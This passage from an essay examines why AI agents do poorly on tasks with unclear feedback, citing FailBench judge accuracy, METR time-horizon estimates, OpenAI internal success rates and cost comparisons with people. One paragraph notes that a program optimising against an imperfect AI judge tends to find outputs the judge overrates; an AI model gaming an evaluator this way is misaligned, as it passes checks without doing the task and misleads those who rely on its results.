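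When a push in Project Fetch sent the ball the wrong way, any of several mistakes could have been the cause, and somebody had to put the ball back before the robot could try again.

Misleading feedback gives a clear but incorrect verdict. On FailBench, which tests whether AI models can tell from images if a robot succeeded, the best of thirteen judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 0.5. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and a robot program works in 10 of 100 attempts. The judge would approve about 8 of the 10 successes and about 21 of the 90 failures, so nearly three quarters of the attempts it approved would be failures.

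Asking the same judge again wouldn't help much, because it would probably make the same mistakes. Better code can even do harm, because a program that tries hundreds of variations and keeps whatever the judge rates highest will tend to find the ones the judge overrates. The agent needs a different kind of observation, such as a scale under the stove or a person who looks.

Sometimes the definition of success is at fault, and neither code nor observation would help. In about a quarter of the failed attempts that OpenRUA's developers analysed, the simulator required something that the instruction didn't mention or that contradicted it, so the robot could have followed the instruction perfectly and still failed.

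### A lasting barrier or a lag

The evidence that messiness is a lasting barrier comes mostly from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Adjusted for impossible requests and faulty tools, that length is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

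Much of this gap may come from differences in whose working time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and on a few jobs from METR's own software, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the companies estimated how long their own experts would take, adjusting for this difference by a factor of 10 would reduce OpenAI's gap from 33 to about 3. But the difference can't explain why the gap is growing, so Naam's argument doesn't depend entirely on whose time is measured.

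The same internal data, reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also show rapid progress. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which means that the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

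The lack of a test does not seem to be the main obstacle for agents, because they do worse at writing code, which is easier to test, than at some other tasks. At OpenAI, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. These tasks probably differ in length and difficulty as well, and the figure for communication could be too high because it is easier to judge a message generously than a program that crashes.

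Whether the difficulty lasts depends partly on why agents do well when answers are checkable. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes two possible reasons METR gives for agents' unusually good results on the MirrorCode benchmark. The tasks have precise specifications that an agent can check its work against, and AI companies may already train their models on similar tasks. If training is the main reason, the difficulty could shrink as developers find ways to score work that is harder to check. In 2025, METR raised the possibility that language models could judge documentation and code quality to provide scores for training. FailBench suggests that such judges aren't yet reliable enough for robots.

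If agents succeed mainly because they can check their work as they go, better training will help less, but a more capable model can still make better use of poor feedback. In the language-model experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, where the older models had found only noise. Models' poor judgement about what to try and what to believe therefore seems more likely to be temporary than permanent.

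A better model can't make a trial faster or cheaper when the limit is the speed of a robot's joints or the length of a season. It can only manage with fewer trials. People work under the same limits, and a plant breeder may get just one harvest a year, so an agent could match them if it learned as much from each trial. METR's language-model experiment comes close to measuring this by comparing how much improvement agents and people get for the same money. The Decoder reports that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and that agents were better value only on budgets up to a limit that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.
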